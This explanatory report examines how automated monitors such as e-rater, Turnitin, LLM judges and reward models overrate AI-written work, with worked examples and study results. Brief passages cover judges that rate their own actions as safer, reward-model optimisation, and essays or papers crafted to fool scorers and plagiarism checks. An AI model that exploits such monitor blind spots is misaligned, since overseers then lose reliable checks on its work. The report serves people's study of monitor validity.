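# Automated monitors that score AI output above human work: how the signal inverts and how to test for it

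## What it means for a monitor's signal to invert

A monitor is any automated tool whose score is used to accept, reject, rank or flag work or actions. Each monitor has a target property, which is what its users want to know about: originality for a plagiarism checker, quality for an essay-scoring engine, relevance for a search engine, and safety for a program that watches an AI agent's actions for signs of danger. Developers designed and tested many of these tools when people produced nearly all the work. AI systems now produce a growing share of it, and some monitors give AI work higher marks than it deserves, in some cases higher than they give to better work by people. The signal inverts when such errors depend on an item's source, meaning whether a person or an AI system produced it.

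### What a score stands in for

No monitor measures its target property directly. An essay-scoring engine, for example, counts grammar errors, measures the length of words and sections, and combines the results into a mark, but it cannot judge the argument. The mark is useful as long as these features go together with quality in the essays being scored. They usually do in human writing, since a student with good grammar and a wide vocabulary has often read and practised more, and tends to argue better too. The correlation need not hold for a language model, which can write faultless sentences around an argument with little substance.

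Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, tested e-rater, the engine that scores essays alongside human raters on the GRE, an American exam for graduate admission. Ten language models wrote 200 essays each, and professional GRE raters marked them from 0 to 6 without knowing that any came from AI. GPT-4o's essays averaged 4.67 from the raters and 5.32 from e-rater. The gap was much wider for the weakest model, an early Llama from Meta, which averaged 1.82 from the raters and 4.04 from e-rater. On human essays, e-rater had agreed well with raters. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to e-rater's language features, which they say are enough for scoring human writing but not for essays with nearly perfect language and shallow meaning.

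Marks from language models can similarly depend on surface features of the text. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compared marks with 33 measurable features of each assignment, most of them linguistic. Human marks correlated reliably with five of the features, and the combined machine mark with 20. The machine correlations were stronger than the human ones for 29 features at Manchester Metropolitan University and 27 at Cambridge, but for only 14 at Nottingham. A correlation with word length or sentence structure is not an error in itself, but it becomes a problem when the machine marks work in which that feature no longer indicates quality.

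The professional *Standards* for testing, quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Validity therefore belongs to a use of a test, and evidence from human essays supports reading e-rater's mark as a measure of quality only for human essays. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument against giving language models human intelligence and personality tests. It compares the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm: the device may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. This case is more extreme than that of most monitors, because a robot has no pulse, whereas an AI-written essay has some degree of quality, which an expert can judge. But the relation between that quality and the score may not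 be the same as it is for human essays.

### LLM judges, reward models, perplexity and AUROC

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to score or compare pieces of work, typically against written criteria such as correctness, relevance and coherence. The work is usually another language model's output, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026). *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the method's popularity to the cost of human evaluation, and lists recurring biases tied to an answer's length, its position in a comparison and whether the judge wrote it.

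A reward model also gives a response a number, but it learns to score from people's preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model until the chosen responses tend to score higher. In the standard version, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer the first response. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Only differences matter, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. Developers mostly use a reward model's scores to train a language model to give responses that score well.

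Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given language model. The model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability in light of the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) explain in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* that at a perplexity of k, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely tokens. Text with low perplexity is familiar to the model, but it can still be false or dull.

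AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a monitor scores a random good item above a random bad one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the monitor scores the bad item higher more often than the good one. Computing AUROC requires a reference judgment, which is an independent measure of the target property that shows which items are good. The reference judgment can come from blinded experts' marks or, for a program, from running its tests.

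### Offset, pairwise reversal and slope reversal

A straight line is enough to show how a score can go wrong:

S = a + bT

Here S is the average score of items whose target property is T. The constant a is the score at T = 0, and the slope b is the rise in score for each extra point of T. Individual scores scatter around the line. A problem arises when a, b or both differ between human and AI items.

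A monitor has an offset when it gives different average scores to AI and human items that are equal on the target property. A pairwise reversal occurs when the monitor ranks an AI item above a human item that is better on the target property, or a human item above a better AI item. In a slope reversal, the score rises with the target property for one source and falls with it for the other. These are working terms for this report, not established ones, and a single monitor can show more than one of these problems.

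Test researchers have long used this linear equation. Sühr and colleagues use one of the same form for the answer to a test question, and explain that a fair comparison between groups requires measurement invariance, which means that members of each group at the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of scores. A weaker condition requires only equal slopes and so allows the intercepts to differ. In work on selection and admissions, Aguinis and Culpepper define predictive bias as a difference between groups in the intercept (a), the slope (b) or both, in the equation that predicts performance. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to LLM judges. In its illustration, two responses have the same quality, 0.5 on the reference scale, but the judge gives 0.65 to its own response and 0.40 to the other model's.

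A hypothetical monitor shows all three failures. It scores essays whose true quality, T, ranges from 0 to 10. Human essays score 1 + 0.8T on average, and AI essays score 5 + 0.2T, except in the last column, where AI essays score 8 − 0.2T.

| True quality T | Human essay, 1 + 0.8T | AI essay, 5 + 0.2T | AI essay, 8 − 0.2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
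| 6 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

If the monitor gives AI essays of quality T a score of 5 + 0.2T, an AI essay of quality 5 gets 6.0 and a better human essay of quality 6 gets 5.8, which is a pairwise reversal. The advantage of AI essays over human essays of the same quality shrinks as quality rises, from four points at T = 0 to zero near T = 6.7, where the two scoring lines cross. An AI essay of quality 0 outscores every human essay below quality 5. Above the crossing, the monitor is biased against AI essays, so an AI essay of quality 9 gets 6.8 while a human essay of quality 8 gets 7.4.

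A developer who checks one source at a time could miss all of this. For example, two human essays have quality 3 and 6, two AI essays have quality 5 and 7, and quality 6 or above counts as good. Within each source, the monitor scores the better essay higher, so the AUROC is 1. Across all four essays, the monitor scores the AI essay of quality 5 above the human essay of quality 6, so it orders only three of the four good-bad pairs correctly and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

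The line 8 − 0.2T produces a slope reversal. An AI essay of quality 3 now scores 7.4, while one of quality 8 scores 6.4. A school that accepts every essay scoring 7 or more would take human essays of quality 7.5 or higher and AI essays of quality 5 or lower. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every AI essay's score would not help, because worse AI essays would still score higher than better ones.

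Real monitors show these patterns too. Tutone and colleagues collected blind ratings of 100 human and 100 AI stories from people and an LLM judge. On creativity, people gave the human stories 3.16 out of 5 and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that chance could easily explain. On nine of the other ten qualities in the survey, the judge's gap in favour of the AI stories was larger than the people's. For novelty, the judge gave the AI stories 4.90 and the human stories 4.20, while people gave them 3.18 and 3.03. The judge's larger gap is an offset, although people also rated the AI stories somewhat higher on authenticity and elaboration.

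The same judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, so its slope for AI work on that quality was zero. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports a similar result. On some criteria, the LLM judge gave all 15 AI-written solutions the same score, so no correlation with the human reviewers' scores could be calculated. A monitor with a flat slope cannot distinguish good AI work from bad, although its signal has not reversed.

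*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of pairwise reversal. Researchers compared anonymous literature reviews in their own fields, and AI systems won only 23.0% of the decisive contests against human drafts. In ratings of overall usefulness computed from the experts' verdicts, human drafts ranked first with 1669 points, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 1449. An LLM judge comparing the same kind of pairs ranked GPT-5.2 first with 2490 and human drafts eighth of ten with 310. Slope reversal has a counterpart in scientific writing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that human-written papers were more likely to be published when their prose was more complex, while AI-assisted papers were less likely to be.

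Researchers use different terms for bias in different monitors. Source bias is a search system's tendency to rank documents with equivalent content differently depending on who or what wrote them. Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the quality warrants. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate a text or action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

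### Noise, merit and evasion

Any monitor makes random errors that will sometimes put a worse AI item above a better human one, so one reversed pair proves little. Random errors go in both directions, so their average shrinks as more items are scored, but an offset stays the same size. Repeating the measurement does not expose an offset either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that LLM judges with highly repeatable scores often had a severe bias towards one position in the comparison. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that judges' scoring biases had a definite structure, unlike random noise.

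Adding a second judge may not help. In Zhao and colleagues' study, two LLM judges from different developers agreed on overall usefulness about 75% of the time, but the main judge matched the experts only about 61% of the time, with ties counted as half a match. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time, so differences in taste are unlikely to explain the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues take the judges' agreement as a sign of a shared preference for surface polish.

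An AI item may also outscore a human item because it is better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the rated quality of applicants' essays rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, especially among international applicants. The ratings came from a language model and would be weak evidence alone, but they correlated at 70% with ratings from five admissions officers. A monitor that scored the newer essays higher would have been at least partly right.

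Spiliopoulou and colleagues show by simulation why a raw gap in scores doesn't measure how much a judge favours its own responses. They hold the favouritism fixed and vary the quality of the judge's responses. When those responses are worse than its rivals', the favouritism offsets the shortfall and the average scores look deceptively close. When they are better, the gap is much larger than the favouritism. Only reference scores can separate favouritism from real differences in quality, which is why statistical tests for inversion compare items of equal quality. It also helps to pair human and AI items on the same task that are as alike as possible in everything but source.

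Evasion requires someone to shape an item to beat the monitor, such as a student who runs a copied essay through a paraphrasing tool. Sühr and colleagues treat gaming benchmarks as a separate cause of inflated scores that would also distort a conventionally sound test. Inversion requires no such intent. The GRE essays that e-rater overmarked were written in response to the ordinary exam question and a request for about 500 words. Training against a reward model falls between the two, because it pushes a model's output towards whatever raises the score without anyone meaning to deceive.

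Judges can also be biased against AI output. Llama 3 8B, one of the judges Spiliopoulou and colleagues examined, scored its own responses lower than their quality warranted. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found a larger effect from labels. They paired 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, with versions by GPT-4, and asked 13 language models which passage better matched the intended style. Without labels, the models chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time. This fell to 29.8% with correct labels and rose to 64.1% when the labels were swapped. Quality cannot explain the change, because the passages stayed the same. People who judged the pairs without labels chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time, and by that standard the models undervalued AI work when it was correctly labeled.

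## Plagiarism checkers and the meaning of an originality score

Plagiarism checkers came into wide use in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the main concern was students and researchers copying text from published work, the web or each other. Two of the best known are Turnitin, which many universities use, and iThenticate, its counterpart for journals. These checkers are meant to assess originality, but their score measures only how much of a document's wording also appears in a database. That overlap is a reasonable substitute when people copy and paste, but it works less well when a language model can reword someone else's idea in seconds.

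### How text matching works

Products differ in their details, but the basic method has three steps. The program splits a document into overlapping sequences of words, looks up each sequence in a database, and reports the share of the document that falls inside a matched sequence:

similarity = words inside a matched sequence ÷ all words in the document

Suppose the database contains the sentence "The committee found no evidence that the new tax had reduced smoking", and a student writes "The committee found no evidence that the levy had reduced smoking". If the checker compares five-word sequences, the student's sentence has seven of them. The first three are in the database, and together they cover seven of the sentence's eleven words, so the similarity is 64%. The result depends heavily on the sequence length: it would be 91% with three-word sequences and zero with eight-word sequences.

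A real report also lists the matching sources. The Markup (2025) published a photograph of a Turnitin report on an essay by a student at a Californian college, which showed an overall match of 38%. Three of the top four sources were other students' papers, and the largest single match was 16%. A teacher still has to interpret this number, because quotations and bibliographies match too. One educator in *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025) warns that students treat the similarity score as a plagiarism score and conclude that rewording the highlighted passages is enough.

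If the student had written "Smoking did not fall after the tax rise, the inquiry concluded", the similarity would be zero, although the finding would still be the committee's. An "originality" of 100% therefore means only that the program found no matching text. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out that text matching can only find sources in its database, and AI-generated essays often have no close match in any database.

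Language models seldom reproduce long passages exactly. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compared models' responses to ordinary requests with ten terabytes of web text. Almost every response shared a 30-character string with the web text, but only about 2.5% shared a 100-character string, and about 0.01% shared a 1,000-character string.

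### Published abstracts that matched themselves

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, a team of medical researchers took 50 abstracts from five leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *Nature Medicine*, and had ChatGPT write a new abstract for each title. They ran both sets through Plagiarism Detector, a free website, and iThenticate. On both tools, a higher score means more matching text. The median score on Plagiarism Detector was 62.5% for the published abstracts and 0% for ChatGPT's. On iThenticate, the medians were 100 and 27. ChatGPT's abstracts therefore looked far more original than the published ones.

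The comparison was unfair because the human abstracts were already online, so the checkers matched them to their own published copies, while ChatGPT's abstracts had no published copies to match. The human abstracts would have scored close to 100 on iThenticate even if every word and idea in them had been new. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that freshly generated text often gets past a text-matching check.

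*Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard* has the same problem. Published abstracts on spine surgery scored nearly 100% on iThenticate, compared with 20.7% for ChatGPT's and 32.1% for those of Bard, then Google's chatbot. The researchers counted 15% or more as plagiarism, so practically every human-written abstract in the sample would count as plagiarized.

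*Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (2023) reports a third experiment, in which researchers gave a ChatGPT-based tool the full text of 30 papers without their abstracts and asked it to write the abstracts. The average similarity between the generated abstracts and the originals was between 2.10% and 4.40%, depending on the format. The human abstracts had no corresponding score, so these figures cannot show that either source is more original, but they do show how little wording two summaries of the same research may share. The low similarity was not a sign of quality either, since experts rated the generated abstracts 4.72 out of 10 and the originals 8.09.

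### Tests with unpublished human text

A fair test needs human text that is not in the checker's database, such as unpublished drafts or writing that appeared after the database was compiled. Researchers at Indiana University and their collaborators used unpublished first drafts of review articles on bone health. For each topic, people wrote one draft, and ChatGPT wrote a second on its own and a third from sources the human writers had chosen. *Use of AI Language Engine ChatGPT 4.0 to Write a Scientific Review* (Margetts, Karnik and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for Alzheimer's disease and bone. *Using AI to Write a Review Article* (Nazzal, Morris and colleagues, 2024) covers the role of nerves in healing fractures. *The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article* (Awosanya, Harris and colleagues, 2024) covers COVID-19, for which the researchers abandoned the ChatGPT-only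 draft because most of the literature was newer than the model's training data.

| Similarity of first draft | Human | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT given the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease and bone (Margetts and colleagues) | 10% | 9% | 36% |
| Nerves and fracture healing (Nazzal and colleagues) | 2% | 6% | 39% |
| COVID-19 and bone (Awosanya and colleagues) | 8% | none | 25% |

ChatGPT did not show the same large advantage here. Working alone, it scored about the same as the human writers on one topic and slightly worse on the other. When given the sources, it produced drafts that matched existing text far more than the human drafts did, on all three topics. Nazzal and colleagues noticed that it often described a study by copying from the abstract. Each figure comes from a single draft, and the writers differed in experience, so the small differences mean little. A low score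 also did not guarantee sound scholarship. In the two drafts that ChatGPT wrote alone, 44% and 78% of the references were wrong, and some of the cited works did not exist.

Aerni and colleagues ran a much larger test, using short stories and explanations from Reddit and film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training data ended and absent from the web text they searched. They had models from four developers do the same tasks and measured the share of each text that lay in strings of at least 50 characters found online. The median for people was zero on all three tasks, while the models' medians were as high as 7.5%.

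Film reviews were an exception on average, because a few people had copied almost their entire reviews. Of 135 human reviews with an overlap of 80% or more, 122 were copies of earlier reviews. Apart from such plagiarism, the models reused more existing text than people did, which is the opposite of what the December 2022 scores seemed to show. But many of the matches were stock phrases that teachers wouldn't call plagiarism, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". The gap also depends on the instructions. When Aerni and colleagues told the models not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap for Meta's Llama 3.1 models fell from about 16% to about 6%.

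Famous writers' work is all over the web, so testing it requires a different method. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, removed from their database every document that copied, quoted or cited the human text under test. They calculated the share of words outside any matching sequence of at least L words, and summed the results over a range of L. Professional writers and historical figures scored on average 66.2% higher on this index than language models, meaning their wording was more original. For novels the gap was 52.2% when only exact matches counted, and 102.5% when close paraphrases counted as well. Exact matching therefore missed much of what the models' prose had in common with existing text. Most of the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the human sample included some of the most distinguished writers in English, so the result may not carry over to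 a current model and an average student.

### Borrowed ideas in new words

Even a fair comparison of wording does not measure the originality of ideas. Earlier evaluations of research proposals and papers written by language models had asked experts how novel the documents were. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to search for existing work that resembled 50 such documents. The experts judged 24% of them to be plagiarised, either because the method matched an existing paper's step by step or because much of it came from earlier work. Turnitin did not find the source for any of the cases that Gupta and Pruthi verified, or for any of the 36 other proposals that they knew to be plagiarised.

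This is strong evidence that text matching misses borrowed ideas. It is weaker evidence of inversion, because a person who carefully rewords someone else's method will also get a low similarity score. The study had no human comparison group, so it is unclear how many human proposals would have failed an equally thorough search. If AI-written proposals contain reworded ideas from other work more often, a checker will overrate them on average, even though it treats every document the same way.

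Similarity checks have failed to stop a great deal of repetition in published health research. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 papers based on NHANES, a large American health survey, that studied the same exposure and outcome in the same population as another paper. The yearly number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled. The timing suggests that AI contributed, but does not prove it. Maupin and colleagues also had language models rewrite published papers deliberately to avoid detection, whereas Aerni and colleagues' experiment used ordinary requests. The three resulting manuscripts scored between 14% and 26% on iThenticate, and no single source accounted for more than 5%. Under publishers' guidance, results like these are generally not a sign of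 plagiarism.

Some newer tools compare ideas directly. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes the Idea Novelty Checker, which gathers papers related to a proposed idea and ranks them by how closely their purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application resemble its own. A language model then judges whether the idea is new. This could catch a reworded method if the search finds the right paper and the model recognises the resemblance. There has been little data for testing such tools. According to *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which introduces a new benchmark, the only earlier public dataset for judging the novelty of research ideas had 51 examples, each labelled only as novel or not. For now, much of the work is left to people. In a commentary, scientists at Northwestern University and the US National Institutes of Health hold researchers who use AI responsible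 for proper attribution, according to Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing*.

### What AI-writing detection adds

Many checkers now also estimate whether a language model wrote the text. At Aalto University in Finland, every master's thesis submitted since January 2025 gets a Turnitin similarity report, which both student and supervisor can read. The supervisor also receives a separate AI report (Aalto University, *The Turnitin similarity and AI reports*). Turnitin Clarity, launched in July 2025, tracks a student's writing throughout an assignment, according to IT Brief UK.

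It makes sense to keep the two reports separate, because an AI report is about how a text was written, whereas originality concerns where its ideas came from. One student may use a language model to polish an argument that is entirely her own, while another rewords a classmate's argument by hand. A perfect AI detector would flag the first and pass the second. Real detectors are imperfect, and *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that they do worse on text that mixes human and AI writing.

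Ordinary copying also continues. According to Turnitin figures published by FE News, 6.16% of submissions since April 2023 had a similarity above 80%, compared with 6.86% in the three years before ChatGPT. Of the recent high-similarity submissions, 91% mainly matched other students' papers.

### Comparing submissions with one another

A checker can also compare submissions with each other, such as all the essays on one exam question. This may reveal AI-written essays that match nothing in a database, because a model that answers the same question many times tends to repeat itself. Zhong and colleagues looked for such repetition in their AI-written essays on two GRE questions. They represented each essay by its trigrams (sequences of three consecutive units of text) and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 0 when two essays share no trigrams and 1 when they contain the same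 trigrams in the same proportions. Pairs of essays by the same model on the same question were generally more alike than pairs of human essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Zhong and colleagues also compared the essays' meaning by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its content. Essays by GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini were especially similar in content, while those by the early Llama model varied about as much as human essays. The researchers see high similarity of meaning as a sign that a model is keeping to the question. Good human answers to a narrow question may therefore be similar too, and a checker that penalised similar content could punish students for staying on topic.

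The remedy works only when several people submit text from the same model. If only one student in a class uses a model, that student's essay has no near-duplicate to match, and students who give the model different instructions will probably get more varied essays than the researchers got from identical requests. False alarms also increase with the size of the pool. A class of 100 produces 4,950 pairs of essays, so if one honest pair in a thousand is similar enough to trigger an alert, there will be about five false alarms. Four students who use the same model form only six pairs with one another, and some of those may fall below the threshold.

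Pool comparison can use subject matter instead of wording. Maupin and colleagues found the redundant health papers by searching thousands of titles for the same exposure and outcome, then checking the titles and abstracts of the matches by hand. This worked because NHANES papers follow a formula and usually name both in the title. Essays and research proposals seldom state their central idea so uniformly.

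## Essay scorers and other checks built on human mistakes

Exam boards use software to mark essays mainly because human marking is slow and expensive. Attali and Burstein call this the greatest obstacle to using written answers in large-scale tests in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*. PTE Academic, an English test, uses fully automated scoring, according to *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026). Many scoring engines largely measure language, including the mistakes people make in it, which gives AI-written essays an advantage.

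### How e-rater builds a score

ETS, which runs the GRE, developed e-rater. The engine first turns an essay into numbers called features. The table shows seven of them, with the averages that Zhong and colleagues report for 200 human GRE essays from 2021 and for two of the ten language models they tested. The first four count errors, and values closer to zero mean fewer errors. A discourse unit is a stretch of text with one function, such as introducing the topic or making a main point.

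| Feature | What it measures | Human | GPT-4o | Llama (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Errors such as run-on sentences | −0.082 | −0.075 | −0.081 |
| Mechanics | Errors in capitals and punctuation | −0.103 | −0.050 | −0.036 |
| Usage | Wrong articles, nonstandard verbs | −0.076 | −0.035 | −0.041 |
| Style | Repeated or inappropriate words | −0.333 | −0.328 | −0.344 |
| Organisation | Logarithm of the number of discourse units | 2.114 | 2.457 | 1.830 |
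| Development | Logarithm of the units' average length | 4.290 | 3.794 | 4.428 |
| Word complexity | Average word length | 5.111 | 5.895 | 4.648 |

Converting the logarithms back to counts gives about eight units of 73 words for a typical human essay and about twelve units of 44 words for a typical GPT-4o essay. "Development" therefore means only that the writer used more words on each point, regardless of content.

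An engine of this kind then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, explain that developers combine the features to predict human ratings, and once used simple methods such as multiple linear regression. A large weight on punctuation means that writers with good punctuation tended to get high marks, whether or not raters cared about punctuation itself. One reason is that these writers often reason well too. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, calls such features indirect indicators of deeper quality in tasks that focus on argument.

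Suppose, to simplify, that raters average an essay's scores for language and reasoning, each from 0 to 6, and that human essays with a given language score average the same score for reasoning. An engine that measures only language then predicts the raters' marks best by giving each essay its language score. Half of that mark is credit for reasoning the engine hasn't measured. An AI essay with 5 for language and 3 for reasoning deserves a 4 but gets a 5. If it had 1 for reasoning, it would deserve a 3 and still get a 5. The excess is half the difference between the language and reasoning scores, so it grows as the reasoning gets worse.

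e-rater and human raters can also disagree about essays by people. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2018 comparison in which e-rater seemed less severe than raters on language errors, overvalued organisation and development, and occasionally undervalued content.

Critics exploited this weakness years before ChatGPT. Les Perelman's BABEL generator takes a list of keywords and produces grammatical nonsense. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* explains that it was built to show that incoherent prose with the right features could get high scores from several engines. Perelman's website, *BABEL Generator*, presents e-rater's scores for 38 of these essays, 19 for each of two GRE tasks. He argues that the engine scored both tasks almost the same way, although one asks for a view on an issue and the other for an analysis of someone else's argument. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), researchers at ETS,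 note that developers build in filters for aberrant responses but cannot anticipate every weakness. A filter for gibberish is little use against essays by language models, which usually make sense and stay on topic.

### Ten models, two sets of marks

The gap between the GRE raters' blind marks and e-rater's varied across Zhong and colleagues' ten models:

| Model | GRE raters | e-rater | Difference |
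|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.66 |
| Llama 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

e-rater gave every model a higher average than the raters did, but it put the models in almost the same order, with only Gemini and GPT-4o changing places. The raters' averages cover a range of 2.96 points and e-rater's only 1.28. This is an offset combined with a slope that is too flat. It isn't a slope reversal, since better models still scored higher.

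The weakest essays gained the most from automated scoring. Raters gave 78% of the Llama 13B essays a 2 or less, which the GRE's scoring guide calls "seriously flawed" or worse, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or more. These essays had fewer mechanics and usage errors than the human ones and about as many grammar errors, and none of e-rater's seven features measures whether an argument makes sense. E-rater still ranked them last, possibly because they had fewer discourse units and shorter words. The scale also limits how much strong essays can gain, since one that deserves a 5 can rise by at most one point.

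Vicuna and Koala are both versions of the same Llama model with further training. That training raised the average score from human raters by about two points, but the average from e-rater by only about half a point.

The link between a model's weakness and e-rater's overmarking depends heavily on one model from 2023. Among the other nine, e-rater's excess over the raters' marks varies only from 0.30 to 0.79. A current model would probably write better essays than any of the ten, and the excess has to shrink as the raters' marks approach 6. But it did not shrink steadily between 2023 and 2024, since it was larger for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.

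The study does not give the human essays' marks, so the comparison with human work is indirect. E-rater had agreed well with raters on human essays, so a human essay that it gave a 4 would usually deserve about a 4. The average Llama 13B essay also got a 4 from e-rater but deserved less than a 2. This implies that there are many pairs in which e-rater would score the Llama essay above a better human essay.

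Zhong and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish human from AI essays using only the seven features. The classifiers were 94.8% to 99.5% accurate, depending on which model wrote the essays. The AI essays must therefore have had combinations of features that were rare in human writing, so an engine fitted to human essays has little data for scoring them. All the AI essays were unedited, and Zhong and colleagues expect lower accuracy on text that people have revised.

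Hao, who co-wrote the study and works at ETS, argues that AI has changed the assumptions behind e-rater and that the results don't show e-rater itself to be flawed. He thinks the problem is most relevant to unsupervised assignments, since a supervised exam can keep AI tools out.

### Engines and rubrics with other biases

Not every essay scorer rates AI essays above human ones. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023), Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues trained seven scoring models on human essays, then used them to score 15,437 human essays and 3,023 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newest scorers, BERT and RoBERTa, are language models pretrained on large amounts of general text. In the comparison with GPT-3.5, BERT gave the AI essays an average of 0.78 and the human essays 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 1. XGBoost, an older method that relies on word lists and simple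 counts, gave the human essays 0.72 and the AI essays 0.65. Older neural networks favoured the human essays by a wider margin.

Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that BERT and RoBERTa may favour GPT's writing because they learned from some of the same text. The older methods had fixed vocabularies and features, so unfamiliar wording may have counted against the AI essays. BERT and RoBERTa were also the most accurate on human essays, so a developer who tested only on human work would have picked the scorers that favour AI.

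These averages adjust for length, which affected scores far more than anything else, and GPT tended to write more than people did. Before the adjustment, on the larger of the two essay collections, the scorers typically gave GPT's essays higher marks than experts had given the human ones. The study compares the scorers' marks with one another, not with human marks for the GPT essays, so BERT's preference may be partly deserved, and XGBoost may still have overmarked the essays it scored lower.

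Large language models now do some of this work without any training on marked essays. Their errors on student writing look different from e-rater's. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that GPT and Llama models tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than human raters did. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) tested 18 models on 1,000 student essays. On 36 of them, at least two-thirds of the models missed the human score by two or more points. The 24 essays they undermarked had a median length of 674 words, and the 12 they overmarked had a median of 236. Some models were lenient and others harsh. Kimi-K2.6 had an average error of only −0.01 points but squeezed the scores into too narrow a range, so an average near zero can hide errors in both directions.

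Human markers can run into a similar problem if their rubric rewards the absence of mistakes. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed the marks that three Korean language and literature students gave to 30 argumentative essays, six by schoolchildren and 24 by AI. The AI essays averaged 71.79 out of 100 and the children's 53.44. Spelling conventions and suitable register (level of formality) accounted for 44.7% of the difference. The AI essays received the maximum mark in all 72 ratings for spelling and in 70 of 72 for register, so these criteria could hardly distinguish one AI essay from another.

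The children had the highest average for natural Korean phrasing and for creative content, and they tied with one model for creative expression. The markers agreed poorly on all three, so these scores are weak evidence that the children wrote more creatively. The study had only six human essays, and its markers had seen labelled examples from the same sources before they helped write the rubric. It is therefore more useful as an example of how a total score can mislead than as an estimate of the AI lead.

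### Complex prose and weak papers

The clearest evidence of a slope reversal comes from scientific papers. Kusumegi and colleagues compared the complexity of the papers' writing with their later success. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities, and 221,000 from the biology archive bioRxiv.

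To measure complexity, they reversed the sign of a standard readability score, Flesch Reading Ease:

complexity = −[206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)]

Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word has a complexity of about −43. With 28 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word, the complexity rises to about −18. The formula does not measure the meaning of the text.

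To identify AI-assisted papers, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then looked for newer abstracts with word frequencies similar to those of the rewrites. They used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of preprints posted since the start of 2023. In all three archives, AI-assisted papers had more complex prose, and the usual link between complexity and publication was reversed among them. The same reversal appeared for syllables per word, certain participle clauses and promotional language.

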